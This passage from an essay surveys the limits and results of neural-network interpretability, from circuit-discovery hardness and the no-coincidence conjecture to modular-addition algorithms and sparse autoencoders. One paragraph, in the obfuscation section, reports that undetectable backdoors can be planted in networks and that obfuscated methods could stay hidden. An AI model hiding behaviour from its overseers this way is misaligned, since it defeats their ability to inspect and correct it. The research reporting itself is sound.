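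Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and they note that the ranking of models depends on which questions people ask. For example, the table lists counting as equally hard for linear models and networks, but a fast method can approximate the count for linear models and probably not for networks. The four questions also cover only single decisions or groups of inputs, not the general method a network follows.

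### Finding circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often look for circuits, small groups of a network's components that carry out one task. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard circuits are to find. One problem they analyzed is finding a circuit of at most a certain size that gives the same output as the whole network for a particular input. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible groups of 20, too many to test them all.

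They proved that many versions of this problem are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Limiting the number of layers doesn't make the problem easy. If standard conjectures hold, then for many versions no fast method can guarantee a circuit even close to the smallest size. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* reaches a similar conclusion about cognitive scientists' expectation that full access to artificial networks will provide a shortcut to theories of the mind.

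Less ambitious searches are feasible. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that gives the right output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would break it, though it may also contain neurons it doesn't need. To find one, a researcher can list the neurons in any order and remove them from the front of the list. The full network gives the right output, so if a network with every neuron removed doesn't, the output must change at some point along the way. By repeatedly halving the range to search, she can find such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. The neurons still present just before the change form a quasi-minimal circuit.

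However, a circuit that matches the network on the inputs a researcher has tested may not match it on others. To rule this out, she would need to know that the two agree on every input, and problems about all inputs can be harder than problems about one. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits that looked convincing turned out to misrepresent the network.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

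A problem can be NP-hard even if most of its cases are easy. The proofs for neural networks use networks built to contain a difficult puzzle. Training isn't designed to produce such networks, and the aircraft networks were much easier to verify than 2³⁰⁰ combinations would suggest. Complexity theorems also describe how the work increases as problems grow without limit, so they don't show that any particular network is beyond explanation.

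On the other hand, nobody has proved that trained networks are easy to analyze. Reluplex ran out of time on some networks with only 300 neurons, and large language models have millions. Adolfi and colleagues think experiments so far suggest that the worst case is a fair guide to practice. They point out that current methods for finding circuits often give conflicting results or produce circuits that don't behave like the full network. These failures could also come from poor methods, just as standard neuroscience methods failed on a chip that engineers already understood.

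The theorems are most useful for showing what tools cannot guarantee. If P ≠ NP, it is impossible in principle to build a fast tool that finds the smallest circuit in every network. A tool that usually works on the networks people train may still be possible.

### Most functions have no short description

Even with unlimited computing power, people can't find a short explanation if there isn't one. A simple counting argument shows that most strings of ones and zeros have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2*ⁿ* strings of *n* bits. The number of possible descriptions with fewer than *n* − *k* bits is

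1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1

Each description can stand for only one string, so fewer than one string in 2*ᵏ* can be shortened by more than *k* bits. For example, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

A function that gives a yes-or-no answer from 100 yes-or-no inputs can be written as a list of 2¹⁰⁰ bits, one for each possible combination of inputs. Most such functions have no exact description much shorter than that list, so no one could explain them both briefly and exactly.

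A network, though, is a description of the function it computes. If Mistral Large 4 stores each parameter in 16 bits, it needs about 17 trillion bits, whereas a list of its outputs for all texts of twenty tokens would have 10⁹⁴ entries. Every function that fits in a usable network is therefore one of the rare functions with a fairly short description. On a smaller scale, Katz and colleagues report that the aircraft networks, which take up less than three megabytes, replaced a table of more than two gigabytes, though their advice sometimes differs from the table's.

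The parameters themselves may be compressible. Søgaard mentions that deleting 95% of them sometimes does little harm. A network with a million 16-bit parameters takes up 16 million bits. After the deletion, the remaining 50,000 parameters take up 800,000 bits, and recording their positions takes about 290,000 more. This saves nearly 15 million bits, and fewer than one in 2^14,000,000 strings of the original length could be shortened that much. The smaller network doesn't behave exactly like the original, so this is evidence only about a close substitute, but it suggests that trained networks are very unlike random strings.

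Proving that a network has no shorter description is much harder than finding one. No procedure can find the shortest description of every string, so a failed attempt to compress a network may only mean that nobody has found the right method.

A short description also may not explain anything. AlphaZero needed no human games, so a short program containing the rules of chess, the training code and a starting number for the random choices could reproduce all its parameters exactly, if engineers fixed every detail of the calculation. Like any other training recipe, this program wouldn't explain how AlphaZero chooses a move. A brief explanation must be a short description that people can use, like the rule about red cylinders and blue boxes.

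### Yampolskiy's argument for unexplainability

Some writers have used results like these to argue that advanced AI will always be partly opaque. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that some decisions of superintelligent systems will never be explainable, "even in principle". He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He accepts that people can explain systems with narrow tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses. His argument relies on the counting argument about compression and on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, not on Rice's theorem.

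The argument from compression has four steps.

1. A useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision.
2. Explaining a decision is therefore a kind of compression that loses nothing.
3. Some strings can't be compressed without losing information.
4. Some decisions therefore have no useful explanation.

The second step is mistaken because the information relevant to one decision isn't the whole model. Yampolskiy describes a bank's network that considers a hundred facts about each applicant. He says an explanation based on the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. But if those two facts guarantee a refusal whatever the others are, they are a sufficient reason in Barceló and colleagues' sense. Telling the applicant this would be brief and completely accurate, although it wouldn't explain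 how the network reached its decision. Some decisions may have no short sufficient reason, but the counting argument doesn't show which ones or how many.

The counting argument proves that incompressible strings exist, but not that any trained network is one, so it doesn't show that any network's decisions are unexplainable. Yampolskiy replies that an AI limited to explainable decisions would sometimes have to make worse ones. This may well be true, but it assumes that the best decisions are sometimes unexplainable, which is what he set out to prove.

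Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that a procedure can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. Yampolskiy suggests pairing an AI's decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, which would mean that some decisions have no explanation. But when a network gives a certain output for a certain input, writing out the finite calculation always proves that it does. Yampolskiy concedes that his pairing need not preserve what a decision is about. If it doesn't, a decision could have an explanation even if its paired statement has no proof.

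He also argues that because a human mind has only finitely many possible states, it can never fully understand a mind with many more. But a mileage counter with a million wheels has 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states, and a child who understands a counter with three wheels can understand it too. Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem, which he also cites, concerns whether a system can understand itself by a strict standard. Even if it can't, someone else might understand it.

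Without the theorems, Yampolskiy's claim is that accurate explanations of some future systems may be too long or too difficult for any human to understand. Mathematics doesn't rule this out, but theorems about strings and proofs can't establish it, because it is a prediction about those systems and human abilities.

### Programs built to be unreadable

Cryptography gives better reasons to think that the workings of some programs could stay hidden permanently. A code would be useless if only a few messages were hard to decipher, so cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case. Many websites store a scrambled version of each password. Scrambling a password is easy, but as far as anyone knows, recovering a good one from the scrambled version would take far too long. A program could scramble whatever a person types and output 1 if the result matches the stored version,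 and 0 otherwise. Someone could read every line of this program and still not know which input makes it output 1.

Program obfuscation aims to hide a program's method by turning the program into another that does the same thing but is much harder to read. Cryptographers have proved that no obfuscator can hide everything about every program except its outputs. But they have designed obfuscators that meet a weaker standard. If two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, nobody with feasible computing power can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. For example, if two programs of the same length sort lists by different methods, a reader of the obfuscated version couldn't tell which method the programmer had used. The security of these obfuscators rests on unproven assumptions that most cryptographers consider reasonable.

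ReLU networks can imitate any logic circuit, so someone could build an obfuscated program into a network. If the assumptions behind obfuscation are correct, then for some possible networks no feasible analysis could recover the original program's method, whatever tools people invent. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person who trains a network can also plant behaviour in it that no feasible test will detect.

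The person who obfuscates a program can keep the original, so the program need not be opaque to everyone. There is no sign that ordinary training works like an obfuscator, and no obvious reason it would, since obfuscation adds a large amount of calculation without making the outputs more accurate. Accidental obfuscation therefore seems unlikely, but the most complicated parts of a trained network may still be unreadable.

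### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center found its own 432-parameter network hard to understand, but it still expects trained networks to have explanations. Its researchers start from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, Gowers would expect somebody to be able to explain why. A trained network makes far fewer errors than a network with random parameters, and this would also be an outrageous coincidence if there were no reason for it.

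Eric Neyman turned this idea into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The conjecture concerns reversible logic circuits, which turn each string of 3*n* bits into a string of 3*n* bits and never give the same output for two different inputs. A circuit *C* has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

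This property would be extremely surprising in a random circuit. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of these inputs has a chance of about 1 in 2*ⁿ* of giving an output that ends the same way. The chance that none of them does is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ ≈ *e* raised to the power −2ⁿ

When *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and roughly 1,024 of their outputs should also end in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

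Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that reverses every bit turns the zeros at the end of the input into ones, so the output can't end in zeros. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some reason that a computer can quickly check. More exactly, there is a fast (polynomial-time) checking program *V* that receives a circuit *C* and a string of advice, and for which both of the following hold:

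- For every circuit *C* with property *P*, there is some advice that makes *V* accept, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of *C*.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes *V* accept.

The advice serves as an explanation, but it need not be a proof. *V* may accept some circuits that don't have the property, as long as it rejects nearly all random ones. If the second condition had to hold for 100% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts think is false. Neyman considers the 99% version much more plausible.

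Obfuscation doesn't obviously refute the conjecture. Suppose someone obfuscates the circuit that reverses every bit. The result might look like nonsense, but the advice could consist of the original circuit and a record of each obfuscation step. *V* could then repeat the steps to check that they produce the obfuscated circuit. The conjecture requires only that a short explanation exist, not that anyone can find it.

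The Center doesn't assume that people would understand the explanations either. Neyman writes that it wants explanations that computers can use, for example to estimate how often a model will do something dangerous, because humans may not be able to understand the relevant parts of a model. If the conjecture is true, that would be evidence against the idea that networks work for no reason, but it wouldn't show that developers could learn the reasons.

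The conjecture remains open. It is true if NP = coNP, so disproving it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance.

The evidence is slight. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the ones with the property had a very obvious structure that explained it. Large circuits might be different. Jacob Hilton, also of the Center, has said that the Center would probably have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had the property, since the property would then no longer be an outrageous coincidence. The March 2025 post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that with one extra assumption, a weak version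 of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. Other researchers have suggested replacing circuits with very wide neural networks with random parameters, because with certain thresholds their outputs are nearly independent.

The Center formulated the conjecture in 2023 and had stopped working on it directly by the time Neyman published it, though its plans still partly depend on it. Neyman says that if the conjecture is false, the Center may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of safety research, describes the Center's current goal as predicting a network's outputs from its structure at least as accurately as by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the results. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on predicting very rare outputs, Hilton proposes this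 kind of comparison with sampling as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

Such a definition would let researchers tell clearly when they have failed. If a network gives a dangerous answer to one in a billion inputs, a million random tests will probably miss it. A claimed explanation of the network should estimate how often such answers occur at least as well as those tests do. The Alignment Research Center says its theoretical work advanced unusually fast in 2025, but it also links to a series of posts by a former researcher, David Matolcsi, about obstacles to its plans.

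## Small networks whose algorithms have been recovered

The theorems about explaining programs leave open whether people can understand the networks that training produces. Researchers have tried to work out how small networks solve simple mathematical tasks. In several cases they recovered a method that nobody had programmed and few people would have guessed. Other researchers then checked how much of the networks these accounts explain.

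### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Their main network is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has about 227,000 parameters, with one layer of attention (which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones) followed by one layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to add nearly all the other pairs correctly.

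A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was too large. The network instead gives each number a position on a circle. For the number *a*, it produces cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the point at angle *wa*. Here *w* is 360° × *k*/113, and the whole number *k* is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network then combines the coordinates of *a* and *b* by two identities from school trigonometry:

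cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

This gives the position of the sum. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn brings a point back to where it started. Finally, it gives each candidate answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

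The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

The sums are easy to follow modulo 5 with a frequency of 1, which makes *w* 72°. To add 3 and 4, the method places them at 216° and 288°, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The identities give

(−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81

(−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59

The point (−0.81, 0.59) is at 144°, which is the position of 2.

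| Candidate *c* | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 144° | 1 |
| 3 | 216° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 288° | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers on a single circle, the best wrong answers would score 0.998, very close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. All five cosines are 1 for the right answer, but they partly cancel for the others. If the frequencies are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

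### The tests behind the account

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the network's embedding, the table of numbers that represents each input. A table with no pattern would contain a little of every frequency. This one contained noticeable amounts of only six of the 56 frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those six.

They then found that ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the weights between the neurons and the output scores almost perfectly. Using these patterns to read the neurons' activations revealed the sines and cosines of *w*(*a* + *b*) expected from the identities, which explained 93% to 98% of the variation in these readings. The cosine formula, with five adjustable numbers, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, of which there are about 1.4 million across all pairs of inputs and all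 candidates.

The team also tested whether the account predicted the effects of changing the network. They replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of one frequency. The error score rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. This suggests that much of what the account leaves out slightly harms the network's performance.

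The account also helped explain how training produced the method. For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the pairs it saw and did badly on new ones. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually built the circular method, but its results on new pairs barely changed. It then lost the memorised answers, and its results on new pairs suddenly improved. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues could see the method forming before the improvement because they knew which frequencies to measure, but they knew this only from analysing the finished network.

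They attribute the change to weight decay, which pushes all the weights towards zero during training, because the circular method needs smaller weights than memorising does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes later work by Varma and colleagues that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. Their theory correctly predicted a new effect, ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the general method loses it. So for this task, researchers have also made progress in explaining why training produced this program rather than another.

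Researchers understand this network far better than the Alignment Research Center's 432-parameter network, so a larger network can be easier to understand than a smaller one. However, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and mathematicians already fully understood the task.

### Another way to add

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They named Nanda and colleagues' method the clock algorithm and found that some networks use a different one, which they named the pizza algorithm. The pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the positions of the two being added. The midpoint usually lies inside the circle, and the answer depends on which slice it falls in.

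For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the midpoint between 216° and 288° lies in the direction of 252°. Doubling this angle gives 504°, which is the same as 144°, the position of 2. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is at 72°, which also doubles to 144°. In general, all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) distinguishes the two methods by what a network does with the coordinates. The clock algorithm has to multiply them, while the pizza algorithm begins by just adding them.

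The pizza algorithm has a weakness. Its score for each candidate is the clock score multiplied by

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|

which is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 3 + 4 this is 0.81, but for 0 + 2 it is only 0.31, because 0 and 2 are far apart on the circle. If two numbers were exactly opposite, the midpoint would be at the centre and would give no direction at all. A second circle can help. With a frequency of 2, the numbers modulo 5 appear in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2, so 0 and 2 are neighbours and the right answer scores 0.81.

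In the networks that Zhong and colleagues studied, the algorithm depended on how much the network could vary its attention. A standard transformer used the clock algorithm, but the outputs of a transformer with constant attention fit the pizza algorithm better. When the researchers isolated any one of the constant-attention network's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula about 75%. With only one circle, this network answered 32.8% of the sums correctly, and it failed where the pizza algorithm would be expected to fail. When the researchers gradually increased the strength of attention across a series of networks, they found a sharp transition from pizza to clock, though some networks may have used both.

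Most of the networks seemed to use neither algorithm. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for future study. The success with modular addition therefore shows only that people can understand some of the programs that networks learn for this task.

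### How neurons double an angle

Even the well-studied networks had an unexplained step. Nanda and colleagues knew what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Zhong and colleagues tried all the inputs to check that the neurons of a pizza network double the angle, but this doesn't show how they do it either. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues worked out the missing step in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024).

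Suppose a layer has eight neurons with directions of 0°, 45°, 90° and so on around the circle. Each neuron outputs the cosine of the angle between its direction and the midpoint's, or zero if the cosine is negative. Its output weights point at twice its direction's angle. For the midpoint at 252°, four neurons are active.

| Neuron's direction | Activation | Direction of its output |
|---|---|---|
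| 180° | 0.31 | 0° |
| 225° | 0.89 | 90° |
| 270° | 0.95 | 180° |
| 315° | 0.45 | 270° |

The horizontal parts add up to 0.31 − 0.95 = −0.64, and the vertical parts to 0.89 − 0.45 = 0.44. The combined output points to about 146°, close to the correct 144°. The midpoint's distance from the centre scales all the activations equally, so it doesn't affect the direction. With more neurons, the result gets closer. The layer estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one for each neuron.

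Yip and colleagues found this pattern in the weights. In their main network, the output angle of nearly every neuron was almost exactly twice its input angle, and the error from using a limited number of neurons was 3% to 5%. The explanation also requires each neuron to have the same main frequency in its input and output weights, which was true of every neuron in only 100 of the 151 networks they trained.

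They also explained why the outputs of their supposed pizza network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with 98% of the variation explained compared with 86%. Each neuron has a weaker wave at twice its main frequency, which raises the score of the right answer when the midpoint is close to the centre. This compensates for the weakness of the pizza algorithm and makes the network's scores resemble those of the clock algorithm. Someone relying on the earlier account could have described the network's main method correctly but been wrong about its scores.

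### One algorithm or several

Whether the clock and the pizza count as different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a single strategy based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine its remainder after division by 15, because each remainder narrows down the possibilities and only one fits both.

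A prime number such as 59 can't be split up like this, but the paper argues that networks use an approximate version. Each frequency favours a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in simpler networks, whose neurons together cover all the frequencies the calculation needs. On this view, the clock and the pizza are two implementations of the same overall method, and asking which description is the true one would be misleading.

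A better description can also make a method look much simpler. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies at once, with no clear pattern. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that the apparent disorder came from the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then they repeat. To multiply 3 by 4, one can write them as 2³ and 2² and add the exponents to get 2⁵, which equals 2¹, or 2. Multiplication therefore becomes addition on a circle when the numbers are arranged in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. Researchers already had the network's weights, but the pattern appeared only when the numbers were in this order.

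### Proofs as a measure of understanding

An account of how a network works can fit the network well and still miss something, so researchers would like to measure how much the account explains. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using the account to prove how often the network is right. If people really know how a network works, they should be able to guarantee this without testing every input.

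Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has attention but no layer of neurons, and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. They pay much more attention to larger numbers, then copy the number that gets the most. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets relative to the others by about 3.4. Given 5, 10, 20 and 21, a network therefore gives about 77% of its attention to 21 and nearly all the rest to 20.

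There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers, and the simplest proof runs the network on all of them. Shorter proofs use the account to skip cases. For example, the researchers proved that if a network is right on certain simple lists, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related lists with four. The table shows four of the 102 proof strategies they tried on every network, with the amount of computing each requires, rounded.

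| Strategy | What the proof relies on | Arithmetic steps | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the network works | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths, and simple lists | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
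| Quadratic | Also a rough limit on what this trend in attention misses | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The unexplained dimensions are the values that someone would still have to measure if the account were correct. Proofs that used more of the account were generally shorter and left fewer dimensions unexplained, but they gave weaker guarantees because they relied on worst-case assumptions about anything the account left out. The 70.2% is the minimum accuracy that the proof guarantees, and the network's actual accuracy may be higher.

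A proof's length and the tightness of its guarantee need to be judged together as a measure of understanding. Trying every input gives a perfect guarantee with no understanding, and a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes one line but holds for any network. A better account of a network should allow a shorter proof of the same guarantee, or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this. In networks whose attention followed the simple trend more closely, proofs that relied on the trend gave stronger guarantees.

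Their main difficulty was small errors with no apparent pattern. If a calculation contains 10,000 independent errors of +1 or −1, the total will typically be around 100, but a proof that assumes the worst must allow for 10,000. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the actual errors were small, but the proof had to allow for errors so large that its guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up. If so, part of a network's success might have no short explanation even when people understand its main method. They suggest replacing proofs with well-founded estimates, much as the Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, now tries to do.

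Yip and colleagues applied the same test to their account of the doubled angle. Without running the network on all inputs, they could guarantee only that the error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3% to 5%, and they say the gap exists because they don't fully understand how the neurons divide up the area under the curve. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test for explanations from any method, since the test rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

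### Rearranging five objects

Proofs of this kind have helped resolve a disagreement about how networks combine rearrangements. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as doing a single one. Chughtai and colleagues studied networks trained to find that single rearrangement from the other two, and concluded in 2023 that the networks represent each rearrangement as a grid of numbers and multiply the grids. In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied the same type of network and task, and concluded that neurons respond to families of rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to second place.

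*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both teams had noticed real properties of individual neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine. The paper described further structure that makes an idealised version of the network treat all pairs of rearrangements alike, so one run is enough to check the idealised version on every pair. A proof then only has to bound how far the real network differs from the idealised one.

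Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tried to prove that each was accurate. For 45 of them, the new account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and the proof took about a third of the time needed to test every pair. It gave no guarantee for roughly half the networks, many of which did not fit the account, for example because they lacked some of the neurons it requires. The account based on families of rearrangements gave no guarantee for any network, though they note that their way of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

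They also repeated an experiment in which Stander and colleagues had altered parts of a network to test their account. They used a network for which that account could not be true, and the results were still in the same direction. Such experiments can therefore refute an account more easily than they can confirm it. The case for the circular method in modular addition is stronger because it also rests on formulas that predict the network's weights and scores.

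### Thousands of explanations for one network

The dispute over rearrangements raises the question of whether a network has just one correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this with networks so small that a computer could list a vast number of possible explanations. The main example has two inputs and two layers of three neurons, and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. XOR is the opposite of the rule for red cylinders and blue boxes.

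An explanation in their sense must identify which logical steps the network carries out and where in the network each step happens. Researchers usually look for such an explanation in one of two ways, and the team tried both.

Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret its parts. One study that did this listed every possible circuit in a network and kept the 85 that gave the right answers without the rest of the network. For each circuit, it looked for ways to read every neuron as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the neuron's activations. It found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

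Other researchers start with a possible algorithm and look for it in the network. One team tested two algorithms for XOR, and counted an algorithm as a match only if changing one of its steps had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them to neurons.

A neuron can be interpreted in several ways because its activation is a matter of degree. Suppose it outputs 0.1 if neither input is 1, 0.5 if one is, and 0.9 if both are. If anything above 0.3 counts as a yes, the neuron computes "or", and if the threshold is 0.7, it computes "and". Both interpretations fit all the data, but saying that the neuron counts the ones describes it more fully than either does. Some of the thousands of explanations may therefore exist only because the experiment reduced graded activations to yes or no.

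A network that does the same job in several circuits can still be understood. Engineers understand an aeroplane that can fly on either of its two engines, even though there is no single answer to which engine keeps it in the air. But it would be a mistake to find one of the network's circuits and treat it as the whole mechanism.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the number of neurons per layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

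Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That would be enough for an engineer correcting a fault, but two explanations that make the same predictions in every case tested so far may make different ones in a new case. Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but simplicity did not single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They are more hopeful about combining several kinds of evidence and about stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for every part of the network or justify leaving it out.

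They also consider the possibility that no test will ever narrow the explanations to one. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with either Lagrange's or Hamilton's formulation of mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Few people would conclude from this that planetary motion is opaque. But physicists can translate between these two formulations, and nobody has shown how to translate between thousands of rival accounts of a network.

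The team accepts that language models differ greatly from networks with only a few neurons, and that the problem may not affect language models in the same way. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why.

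## How much of a large language model has been explained

Nobody has worked out the whole method a large language model uses, although researchers have done this for small networks that do modular addition. In large models, researchers can name many of the concepts the models use and have traced some of the steps behind particular answers. How much of a model this explains depends on what they measure.

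### Rewriting activations as features

Because of superposition, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that turns the activations of one layer into a list of active features. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the layer's activations at each token. They then train the autoencoder to represent each set of activations with a few features from a large dictionary, and to reconstruct the activations from those features.

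*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the basic design as two equations. If *x* is the list of activations at one token, then

strengths = ReLU(*W*₁(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

rebuilt *x* = *W*₂ × strengths + *b*

1. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed list of numbers, *b*, from the activations.
2. For each feature in the dictionary, it takes a weighted sum of the remaining numbers, adds a bias from the list *c*, and replaces a negative result with zero. This gives the feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features.
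3. It multiplies the direction of each active feature (a column of *W*₂) by the feature's strength, adds up the results, and adds *b* back.

Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt activations and penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. Nobody specifies what the features should mean. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and then label it, for example as "Texas".

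An autoencoder can rebuild activations inaccurately even with a perfect dictionary, as the earlier example of three features sharing two dimensions (French text, a dog and a price) shows. For a French text that mentions a dog, the layer stored (0.5, 0.87). Suppose the autoencoder has the right three directions, uses them for both reading and rebuilding, and has zeros for *b* and *c*. It gives French and the dog a strength of 0.5 each and the price a strength of 0. Adding half of each direction gives (0.25, 0.43), so the autoencoder has found the right features but rebuilt the activations at only half their size.

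Researchers test how much of a model's behaviour survives this rewriting by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and letting it continue. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Such a model can still write fluently, so a large part of GPT-4's ordinary behaviour survived. But the lost part includes whatever made GPT-4 better than models trained with less computing power, which is probably what people most want to understand.

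### What the dictionary leaves out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the difference between a model's original activations and the versions rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder. They used existing autoencoders for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and for Meta's Llama 3.1, models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted simple formulas to 150,000 of about 247,000 sets of activations and tested the formulas on the rest.

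The errors were surprisingly predictable. A weighted sum of the original activations accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error. Similar sums accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error itself, depending on the autoencoder. Shrinkage like that in the French example was not the main reason. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

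Engels and colleagues think that the predictable part of the error contains many ordinary features that the dictionary has not yet learned. This part shrank as the dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, however, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size across dictionaries of very different sizes, as long as a similar number of features were active. When the team trained a separate autoencoder on each part, the one for the unpredictable part was less accurate and its features were harder to interpret. Leaving out the unpredictable part still made the model's predictions worse, in proportion to that part's size.

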